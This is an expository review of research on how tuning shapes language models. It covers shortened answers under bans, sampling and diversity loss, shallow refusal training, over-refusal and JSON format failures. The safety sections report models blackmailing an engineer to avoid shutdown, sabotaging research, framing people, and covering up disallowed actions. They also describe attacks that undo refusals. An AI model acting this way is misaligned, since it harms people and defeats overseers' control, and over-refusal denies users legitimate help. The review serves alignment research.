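To test whether models that give short answers when banned from using either commas or "the" can write longer ones, the researchers had three models answer ten prompts freely and then rewrite their answers under each ban. When the models answered under a ban in one step, Llama kept 49% of its usual length, Mistral 52% and Qwen 13%. When they rewrote a free answer, they kept 96%, 91% and 59%. Qwen's free answer on how vaccines work had 402 words. Its one-step answer without "the" had 55, and its rewrite had 323.

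This test measured only length, but it shows that the models could write long answers within the rules. Qwen is a partial exception, because its comma-free rewrites still reached only 40% of the usual length.

The researchers call the problem a failure of planning and looked for the plan inside the network. They used a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts something from a network's internal activations. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) had already proposed probing for features of a response, such as its length, before the model generates any of it. Here the researchers took the activations at the last token of 120 prompts, made up of the 40 questions with no ban, with the comma ban and with the ban on "the". They scored the predictions of answer length by

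$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (n_i - \hat{n}_i)^2}{\sum_i (n_i - \bar{n})^2}$$

where $n_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $\hat{n}_i$ the predicted length and $\bar{n}$ the average length. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The best scores ranged from 0.51 for Mistral to 0.94 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and were generally higher for models that lost more under the bans.

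These scores have a simpler explanation than a plan. If a ban cuts Qwen's answers to about an eighth of their length, a probe can predict length well just by detecting whether the prompt contains a ban. It will also do better in models whose answers shrink more. Testing the probe separately on free and restricted prompts would remove this shortcut, but the published scores combine the two. A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *How Much is Left?* (2026), a later study of how models encode their remaining output length, tests this by steering the model along the direction the probe decoded.

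On base models the same probes did worse than guessing the average, scoring −4.04 for Llama and −0.59 for Qwen. The researchers take this as a sign that tuning introduced the plan. But they had only 30 samples for the base models, and a probe that reads thousands of activations can easily fit noise in so few. Base models also aren't trained to stop when an answer is complete, which alone may make the length of their output hard to predict.

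The researchers also measured perplexity to check whether long comma-free text is too improbable for a model to produce. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. For the base Llama, the rewritten answers had 1.15 times the perplexity of the free ones, so they were hardly unusual. The ratio was 1.51 for Mistral and 2.54 for Qwen, the model that recovered least by rewriting.

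The rewriting result is the most convincing of these because it shows directly that content missing from a one-step answer was still available to the model. But it comes from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently internally. The only closed model in the study was GPT-4o-mini, which is now far behind the best models.

### Forbidding the friendly opener

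Few people ask for an explanation without commas, so the researchers also tested the tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with four instructions that a business might use. Under one instruction, the model had to skip greetings and phrases such as "Certainly!" and start with the first substantive sentence. Qwen's answers fell from an average of 448 words to 113 and lost 40.4% of their comprehensiveness, while Llama's lost 17.6%.

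Qwen lost 20% and Llama 13% when asked for a strictly professional tone, and each lost about 27% when asked for hedged wording. Both lost even more when asked for plain language, but some of that loss was intended, since the instruction was to avoid all technical jargon.

The researchers suggest that the opener triggers the full answer, so blocking it blocks the rest. Their own example does not fit this well, because Qwen's free answer about vaccines began "Vaccines work by", with no opener, and still ran to 402 words. Qwen may instead treat a request to skip the pleasantries as a request to be brief, which is often what people mean by it. Under either explanation, an instruction about tone changed the content. A developer who bans greetings to keep a parser working might therefore get less informative text.

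Further training on one style can similarly make a model worse at others. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, trained the already tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 1,000 examples. Every request in a set asked for a list in some sets and a poem in others. The model's answers improved on test requests in the same style and generally got worse on those in other styles. Mixing in training requests with the style wording removed made the improvement smaller. Ordinary tuning data is much more varied, so this experiment shows the effect of training on a narrow style rather than of tuning in general.

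### Scoring answers singly and in pairs

An evaluation can easily miss this kind of loss, because a short answer can be accurate and clear, and a judge that sees it alone has no fuller answer to compare it with. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers one at a time, the bans appeared to lower quality by 3.5% on average. When it saw the free and restricted answers together, the drop was 23.4%. For the list ban, the drop was zero with single scoring and 12.9% with paired scoring.

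Part of the gap between single and paired scores comes from the judge's instructions. The judge averaged four qualities, including clarity, when scoring single answers, but rated comprehensiveness and was told to use the full scale when scoring pairs. Putting a long answer beside a short one may also exaggerate the difference. The human raters saw pairs too, so their agreement with the paired scores does not establish how large the loss was. Still, single scoring clearly missed a great deal, since the comma ban cut the length of Llama's answers by more than half but lowered their single scores by only 5.4%.

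### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Tuning can also make a model worse at choosing according to probabilities it can describe correctly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that when GPT-4o was asked 200 times to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time. When the percentages were swapped, it chose B every time. Yet when asked for the probabilities, or for a list of 20 such choices, GPT-4o got the proportions almost exactly right.

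They measured the error as the total variation distance between the model's choices $P$ and the target $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

A perfect match scores 0, and always choosing A when the target is 70/30 scores ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Across five targets, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers, tuning raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen. The base models were not good samplers either, and all three failed on both uneven five-way targets. In one case, tuning brought Llama closer to a 70/30 split.

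The base models had three worked examples in their prompts, while the tuned models had a normal chat prompt, so the prompts might explain the difference. To rule this out, the researchers kept one prompt and changed only the weights, moving them in steps from base to tuned:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Qwen's error rose from 0.198 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.459 at $\alpha = 1$, which is the released assistant. It reached 0.519 at $\alpha = 1.25$, which exaggerates the effect of tuning. The weight changes from tuning therefore worsen sampling.

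More training does not always increase the error. A version of Qwen with extra pretraining on code had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the ordinary base model's. But OLMo-2's error grew with every tuning stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after training against a checker.

The researchers blame rewards that score one answer at a time. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, the expected reward is $\sum_i p_i r_i$, which is highest when the model always gives the best-scoring answer. The model gets no extra reward for giving two answers in the correct 70/30 proportion. This explanation fits the later stages of tuning better than it fits supervised tuning, where the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in its training data.

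The base comparison covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but newer assistants show the same weakness to different degrees. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 picked its most common answer, 73, in only 11%. The problem matters for researchers who use models as simulated survey respondents. When GPT-4o played the same imagined person and answered the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57 of 100 cases.

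### Chat templates and loss of variety

Tuned models also write less varied text. One cause is the chat template, the fixed markers that software places around each message. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five tuned models' responses to the same instructions with the full template and with no template. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, the average difference in meaning between Llama-3-8B's responses to the same prompt was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it, on a scale where identical responses score 0. Raising the sampling temperature did not close the gap, and asking the model to be creative closed it on only a few tasks.

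Some of the extra variety may come from worse answers. When Yun and colleagues tuned a small Llama model with a chat template, it scored 31% on IFEval, a test of explicit constraints, when prompted with the template and 16% without it. But a copy trained without any template markers also scored 31%, produced more varied output than the template version on eight of nine tasks, and got higher ratings from a reward model. At least in this small model, tuning could improve the answers without tying them to a template.

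The training data also affects how much variety a model loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared 16 answers to each prompt from several versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The final chat model kept 34% of the base model's variety in meaning, and the final reasoning model kept 38%. Most of the reasoning model's loss occurred during the supervised stage, when it trained on responses from only two teacher models. Turning off its written reasoning did not restore the variety, which suggests that the loss is in the weights. That test left the chat template in place, so it does not conflict with the template result.

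Training against a checker does not have to narrow a model's answers much, since models trained this way directly from the base model kept 93% of the variety. The effect seems to depend on the training that came before. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety fell at every stage of OLMo-2-7B's tuning, including the last, whereas the same kind of final stage slightly raised it in Olmo 3's reasoning model.

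Losing variety is sometimes an improvement, because part of a base model's variety consists of wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the lost variety was among correct solutions. The loss can't be justified this way in creative writing. An LLM judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but those stories had 63% less variety in meaning. Their vocabulary and phrasing became more varied over the same training, so a reader who looked only at the wording would not notice that the stories had become more alike.

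## Does safety tuning change more than the way a model refuses?

A model that politely declines a harmful request may have learned to avoid harmful content, or it may only have learned to open its reply with an apology. The two look the same in ordinary use. The apology is easier to learn, because tuning teaches repeated phrases fastest and refusals constantly repeat the same few phrases.

### The opening words of a refusal

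In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's tuned Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then tested how well such openings worked in base models, which had no safety training. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. The base Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write "I cannot" seldom go on to comply, so a model that has only learned to continue text will usually continue the refusal.

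To see whether tuning exploits this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the tuned and base models' predictions at each position $k$:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that the models could choose. It is the KL divergence, which is also used to measure drift in training against a checker, and it is zero where the two models assign identical probabilities. If the tuned model gives "I" a 96% chance of being the first word and the base model gives it 2%, the divergence is about 3.6, treating all other words as one alternative. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

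The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ helps explain why training might stop there:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering the first factor alone, and the usual methods give little incentive to lower the second. Human-written training examples don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards only replies the model generates, and once those nearly always open with a refusal, almost nothing harmful is left to penalise.

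The divergence curve can't show that safety training is shallower than other tuning, because Lin and colleagues found a similar convergence between tuned and base models in ordinary answers. This happens partly because a longer text leaves less doubt about the next word. The experiment with refusal openings is stronger evidence, but it shows what a few words can achieve and doesn't rule out other changes.

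Another test suggests that those first tokens matter. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, a task unrelated to safety, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they strongly penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The tuned Gemma lost hardly any safety with or without the penalty, so this fragility varies between models.

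### Teaching a model to refuse later

The remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed was to train on examples in which a reply starts harmfully, breaks off and becomes a refusal. They wrote 256 of these and gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

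In the first term, $r$ is the refusal and $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful reply. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number up to 100. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ and the model's own earlier answers $y'$, so that the model keeps its usual behaviour elsewhere. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

After this training, the model differed from its base version well beyond the opening of a reply. In eight tests with published attacks, the original model produced harmful output between 36.5% and 84.3% of the time, compared with between 1.0% and 19.0% for the retrained model. General helpfulness fell slightly, from a 51.8% to a 49.5% win rate against an older OpenAI model.

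Training a model to refuse at any point in a response makes its refusals much more robust, but it still teaches the model only about refusing. The model learns that "I cannot" may follow any word, even mid-sentence, and it can learn this without better understanding which content is harmful.

Preference training can also affect a reply beyond its opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Total suppression was about three times as large with staged training in all three models. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO, so standard DPO also had some effect past the opening. But the unsafe responses resembled those in the training data, so these figures do not show how either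 method handles unfamiliar kinds of harm.

### What happens inside the network

As a model reads and writes, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that, in the chat models it examined, removing one such direction lowered refusal rates and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. On this account, safety tuning mostly installs something like a switch for refusal.

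In a later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a separate refusal direction for each of 11 groups of requests, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests for things a model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Strengthening any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, but the kind of refusal differed. The model might cite a policy, ask for missing context or gently deflect.

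Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into smaller features. They found a core set that many kinds of refusal share, and others specific to particular styles and subjects. The style of a refusal and the decision to refuse are therefore partly separate inside these models, which fits the idea that tuning can improve one without the other.

A model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it as different directions in their activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar within replies. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn at different points in a reply. The later they inserted it, the more clearly the activations at the marker distinguished harmful from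 harmless text. The words the model had just written gave a much weaker signal.

"Shallow" accurately describes how safety tuning changes some models' output, but it understates those models' ability to detect harm. That ability may not come from safety tuning, since a base model could have learned much of it from the large amount of text about crime and injury in its training data.

Tuning also seems to leave some of the refused information in the model. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) chose questions meant to draw refusals, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They obtained the tuned models' answers, then trained a probe to predict those answers from activations recorded while the model read a harmless sentence that only named the country or occupation. For Gemma-2-9B, the correlation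 between predictions and answers was around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. Results were weaker for two smaller models.

They then trained probes on the base models, which do not refuse, and applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. For many attributes, these probes predicted the tuned models' answers about as well as probes trained on the tuned models themselves, but they did worse on political figures and invented names. This roughly fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since tuning appears to have suppressed the answers without removing the associations behind them.

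"Knowledge" is too strong a word for those associations, because the researchers had no correct values to compare the answers with and many of the attributes are ill-defined. A probe that picked up a country's wealth might predict its supposed IQ quite well. The published correlations also come from the best-performing layer of the network, which tends to make them higher. Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that the models use these associations, because the models' choices between pairs of occupations sometimes matched the probe's ranking. But the models usually refuse those comparisons too, so the matches are weak evidence that the associations influence ordinary answers.

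### Refusing harmless requests

A model over-refuses when it refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. A doctor who asks what dose of metformin is dangerous may be treating an overdose, and a programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program. A model that refuses because of the word "dangerous" or "kill" helps neither of them, even if it apologises politely.

A refusal rate on harmful requests means little by itself, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Test sets such as XSTest therefore include harmless requests with alarming wording.

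Joad and colleagues tested models on 200 prompts that included both harmful and harmless requests. As they strengthened any one of the 11 refusal directions, refusals of both kinds rose in parallel until the models refused nearly everything, so none of the directions made a model better at telling the two apart. The researchers had chosen prompts so that the unmodified models handled half of them wrongly. The experiment therefore shows how refusals respond to this intervention, not how often people encounter over-refusal in ordinary use. Pushing a whole network in one direction is also crude, and the model's own decisions may be finer than the experiment could reveal.

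Over-refusal is often taken as a sign that a model has learned to recognize alarming words instead of harm. If harmfulness and refusal really do have separate representations, the model may instead be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but its refusals depend too little on that difference. Under either explanation, training has tied refusal too closely to how a request sounds.

The same fault can appear in the opposite direction. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to decide between complying and refusing. Two differently worded prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model supplied them in full for one prompt and gave a one-line apology for the other. The framing changed o3's safety decision because its training emphasised the user's apparent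 intent over the content of the answer.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's response was to train GPT-5 on what it calls safe completions. Supervised examples first teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a short reason and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply $i$ for helpfulness $h_i$ and safety $s_i$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

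$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safer way to reach a legitimate goal. With some invented scores, the rewards for a risky request might look like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare apology | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
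| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

A bare but courteous refusal now scores very low, so tone alone is no longer enough for a high reward. The last row shows a drawback of multiplying the scores: a helpful reply that slightly breaks the rules can score higher than a fully safe one. The result depends largely on how strictly the safety grader treats borderline cases.

OpenAI also changed the rule behind the safety score for illicit behaviour. The score used to depend on whether a user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, though it should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to hurt someone.

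Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four replies to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones. It was also substantially more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, although those models differ in many other ways.

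The gain in helpfulness may be overstated because the researchers averaged helpfulness only over safe replies. If the refusal-trained model tends either to comply fully or to apologise, this average excludes its useful but unsafe answers and keeps its apologies. The safety result does not have this problem, and it concerns what the replies contained, so the training changed more than the wording of refusals.

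A model's refusals can become more constructive without any change in how well it judges what to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that turns refusals into explanations with alternatives, which may well help users, but deliberately leaves the boundary between answering and refusing where it was.

### Training on reasons

Models can also behave unsafely when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in fictional workplaces where they had tools and a motive to misbehave, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to safety training that did not carry over from chat to tool use. Almost all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat.

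Researchers tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. The blackmail scenario was published after the model's pretraining, so the model couldn't have memorised it.

| Further training | Approximate tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
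| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an assistant refusing to do almost exactly what the tests tempted it to do, but training on them led to only a small improvement. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values worked far better. The advice data worked as well as the largest set with about 1/28 as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma in those examples and the assistant only gave advice.

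This result also depended on Claude rewriting each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. With the advice format alone, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that the reasons in particular made the difference, but the experiment can't establish this because the rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways.

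Training on dilemmas like those in the original tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, harder automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Both methods would have looked successful on the original tests alone. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training.

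Training on text other than conversations could also help. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Performance on the workplace tests also improved faster when the chat training was more varied, with different accompanying instructions and descriptions of tools added to harmful requests, though the tools were of no use for those requests.

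The models' responses still depended partly on wording. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also described their values differently depending on whether they were asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think, and Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

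### Which training carries over?

Models can learn different values from the same examples of good conduct, depending on their earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both identical alignment training, and the models learned different values.

Filtering out bad examples doesn't reliably remove unwanted habits either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced such habits in a version of Google's Gemini, including blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote its training responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the habit, but dropping the prompts did not. A similar effect might explain why the examples of plain good conduct did so little for Sonnet 4,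 since filtering for the right action leaves the writing model's other traits in the text.

However, targeted training sometimes improves behavior beyond the tests it was designed for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once while preserving general ability, which may have ruled out fixes that suited only one test. These results weaken the claim that training on a measured failure always just hides it.

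Anthropic's researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team wants to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to find the causes of such behaviour and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The incidents show that safety training still leaves gaps in models much newer than Llama-2, but they don't show how often any particular method fails.

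Training on examples of refused chat requests seems mainly to teach a model how to begin a reply, at least in the small models that researchers have measured token by token. Recovery examples make the same refusal harder to override. OpenAI's reward for the content of the whole answer also changes what users receive. The best evidence that training changes behavior in settings unlike those it covered comes from varied material that explains why an action is right, and from targeted methods that developers check against tests they did not train on.

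## Why do tuned models still produce invalid formats?

Qi and colleagues found that a refusal depends mostly on its first few words. In output meant for a program, however, an error at any point can make all of it useless. A model can therefore get almost every token right, and so have a very low training loss, while a large share of its outputs fail.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a reply contains $n$ tokens that its structure depends on, such as brackets, commas, quotation marks and field names. If the model gets each of them right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole structure is valid is

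$$P(\text{valid}) = p^{\,n}$$

The supervised loss is an average over tokens. Where only one token is correct, that token's loss is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. For 300 structural tokens, the two quantities compare like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Valid outputs | Loss per structural token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 0.0101 |
| 0.999 | 74% | 0.0010 |
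| 0.9999 | 97% | 0.0001 |
| 0.99999 | 99.7% | 0.00001 |

Raising the probability of a valid token at each step from 0.999 to 0.9999 cuts the failure rate for a 300-token output from 26% to 3%, but it lowers the loss by only 0.0009 nats per token, or 0.27 nats in total. Raising the probability of one adjective from 10% to 13% would lower the total loss by about the same amount.

Training also pushes the correct token's score up less as that token becomes more probable. By the formula given earlier for the slope of the loss, the push is $1 - p$, so a bracket with probability 0.999 gets a thousandth of the largest possible push. Yet longer outputs need higher accuracy on each token. With 3,000 structural tokens, a model that gets each one right with probability 0.9999 produces valid output only 74% of the time.

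Preference training may not correct invalid formats, since a judge can overlook a misplaced bracket. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, added one extra bracket to each of about 13,400 short Python answers and asked a language model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, whether each answer was correct. None of the altered programs could run, but the judge still accepted 60.2% of them, compared with 84.1% of the same answers before the change. This judge is an older open model that had to reply with a single character, without reasoning, so a stronger one might catch more. But it was grading code for correctness, and a judge comparing two replies for helpfulness has less reason to check brackets.

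*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) expresses the difference between prose and code as a tolerance. An output $\hat{Y}$ is acceptable if its distance from a reference answer $Y$ is small enough:

$$d(\hat{Y}, Y) \le \eta$$

For prose, $d$ can be a difference in meaning, so many wordings are acceptable. For code, it can be an exact match or the result of a set of tests. A reply can open with "Sure" or "Of course" and be equally polite, but no other character can replace a required comma.

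Averaging has a similar drawback when the aim is to get values right. *TAB-PO* (2026), a method for training models to extract labelled data from text, counted the tokens that determine whether an extraction is correct, which were labels and quoted passages rather than punctuation. These made up 20.0% of the tokens in one dataset and 13.4% in another, but standard preference training gives them no more weight than the rest. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) gives JSON punctuation no weight at all in its preference loss. That may improve the labels, but the loss then doesn't directly train the model to close its brackets.

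The $p^n$ calculation shows how errors compound, but it doesn't predict real failure rates, because real errors are not independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks can drop more steeply with length than the formula allows, as the error rate per step also grows. Failure rates also depend on how the software picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, it never misses a bracket with a probability of 0.999. Errors then occur only where a wrong token is the most probable, and they recur every time.

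Many failures do seem to be of this repeatable kind. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models, whose outputs matched the schema in 78.6% to 92.9% of cases. The failures stayed much the same when the researchers changed the randomness of sampling.

### Habits from chat and ordinary text

Some of these repeatable errors are habits that are useful in a chat window. Tuned models format their answers in Markdown, a markup for headings, lists, bold type and blocks of code. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to tell which model had written a text from its Markdown elements alone. They were right 73.1% of the time for commercial chat models and 77.7% for open tuned models, but only 38.5% for base models, which was marginally better than guessing. Models therefore seem to acquire strong formatting habits during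 tuning.

One habit that makes output invalid is the code fence, a line of three backticks before and after a block of code. Chat software uses the fence to display JSON neatly, but a strict parser fails at the first backtick. If most of the JSON in a model's training conversations has a fence around it, a request to leave the fence out has to override a pattern learned from many examples. The same goes for an introductory sentence such as "Here is the list".

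Other habits probably come from pretraining. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent that had to send its keyboard input inside a JSON field. It wrote a line containing `fopen("model.bin", "rb")`, which is correct C, but inside a JSON string each of those quotation marks needs a backslash before it. The parser could not read the reply, so the software rejected the command. The parser could supply missing closing braces and strip surrounding text, but neither repair fixes unescaped quotation marks inside a field.

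The software around a model can also favour prose over structure. Many programs apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. A positive score $z$ becomes $z/\theta$. An unused token whose score is $g$ points lower then wins if

$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

If a closing brace has a score of 20, a repetition penalty of $\theta = 1.3$ lowers that score by 4.6. A wrong token can then outscore the brace even if the model gave the brace almost 100 times the probability. The penalty discourages loops in prose, but JSON has to repeat its braces, commas and quotation marks. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) measured the effect on 200 real schemas. The share of valid outputs fell from 97% to 95.5% at $\theta = 1.1$ and to 23% at $\theta = 1.3$. The model's weights were the same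 throughout, so tuning is not always the cause of an invalid format.

### Syntax, schema and content

An output can be wrong at three levels, which the clinic's list of medicines illustrates:

| Level | Requirement | Example of a failure | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The reply is JSON and nothing else | "Of course!" before the data, or a comma after the last medicine | Run a parser |
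| Schema | The fields, types and limits match the request | "500 mg" where the dose must be a number | Run a validator |
| Content | The values agree with the source | A dose of 5,000 where the note has 500 | Compare with the note |

Invalid JSON and wrong values in valid records need different remedies, so *The Constraint Tax* (2026) puts them in separate error classes. Sending a reply back after a parsing error can repair invalid JSON, but it does not correct a wrong value in a valid record.

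Long outputs are often syntactically invalid because they stop too early. *templar* (2026), a system that builds templates for radiology reports, examined 409 outputs from locally run models. Even after the software removed code fences and written reasoning, 28.1% failed to parse, mostly because the text broke off. Sometimes a model abandoned its JSON in the middle of a string and started again, which the parser reported as an invalid character. In *ExtractBench* (2026), trailing commas and incomplete JSON made up 39% of the errors when the schema was only in the prompt.

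Schema failures are more varied. The small models often put numbers in quotation marks, writing "4.98" instead of 4.98, or placed fields in the wrong part of the record. Schema size also matters. In *ExtractBench*, no output for US company filings met a schema with 369 fields.

### Nearly 4,000 attempts at following a schema

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Amit Verma, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count of such failures. Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. All nine answered questions about Wikipedia articles, and six also answered questions about company finances. They worked in three steps: identify the people and things in the question, gather facts about them, and write an answer. Each step had its own schema, which Verma stated only in the prompt, along with an instruction to return JSON without code fences or other text. A program called Pydantic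 checked every reply. If a reply failed, the software sent the model the error message and let it try again up to three times.

This produced 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 failed. Verma's classifier gave each failure one main cause:

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list outside the length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier that breaks the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
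| The schema itself returned instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Introductory prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other parsing error | 1 | 0.1% |

Failure rates under the main version of the schemas ranged from 3.5% to 66.1%:

| Model | Attempts | Failure rate | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | Code fence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | Code fence |
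| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | Schema returned |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | Length |
| GPT-4o-mini | 242 | 13.6% | Identifier pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | Identifier pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | Length |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | Identifier pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | Identifier pattern |

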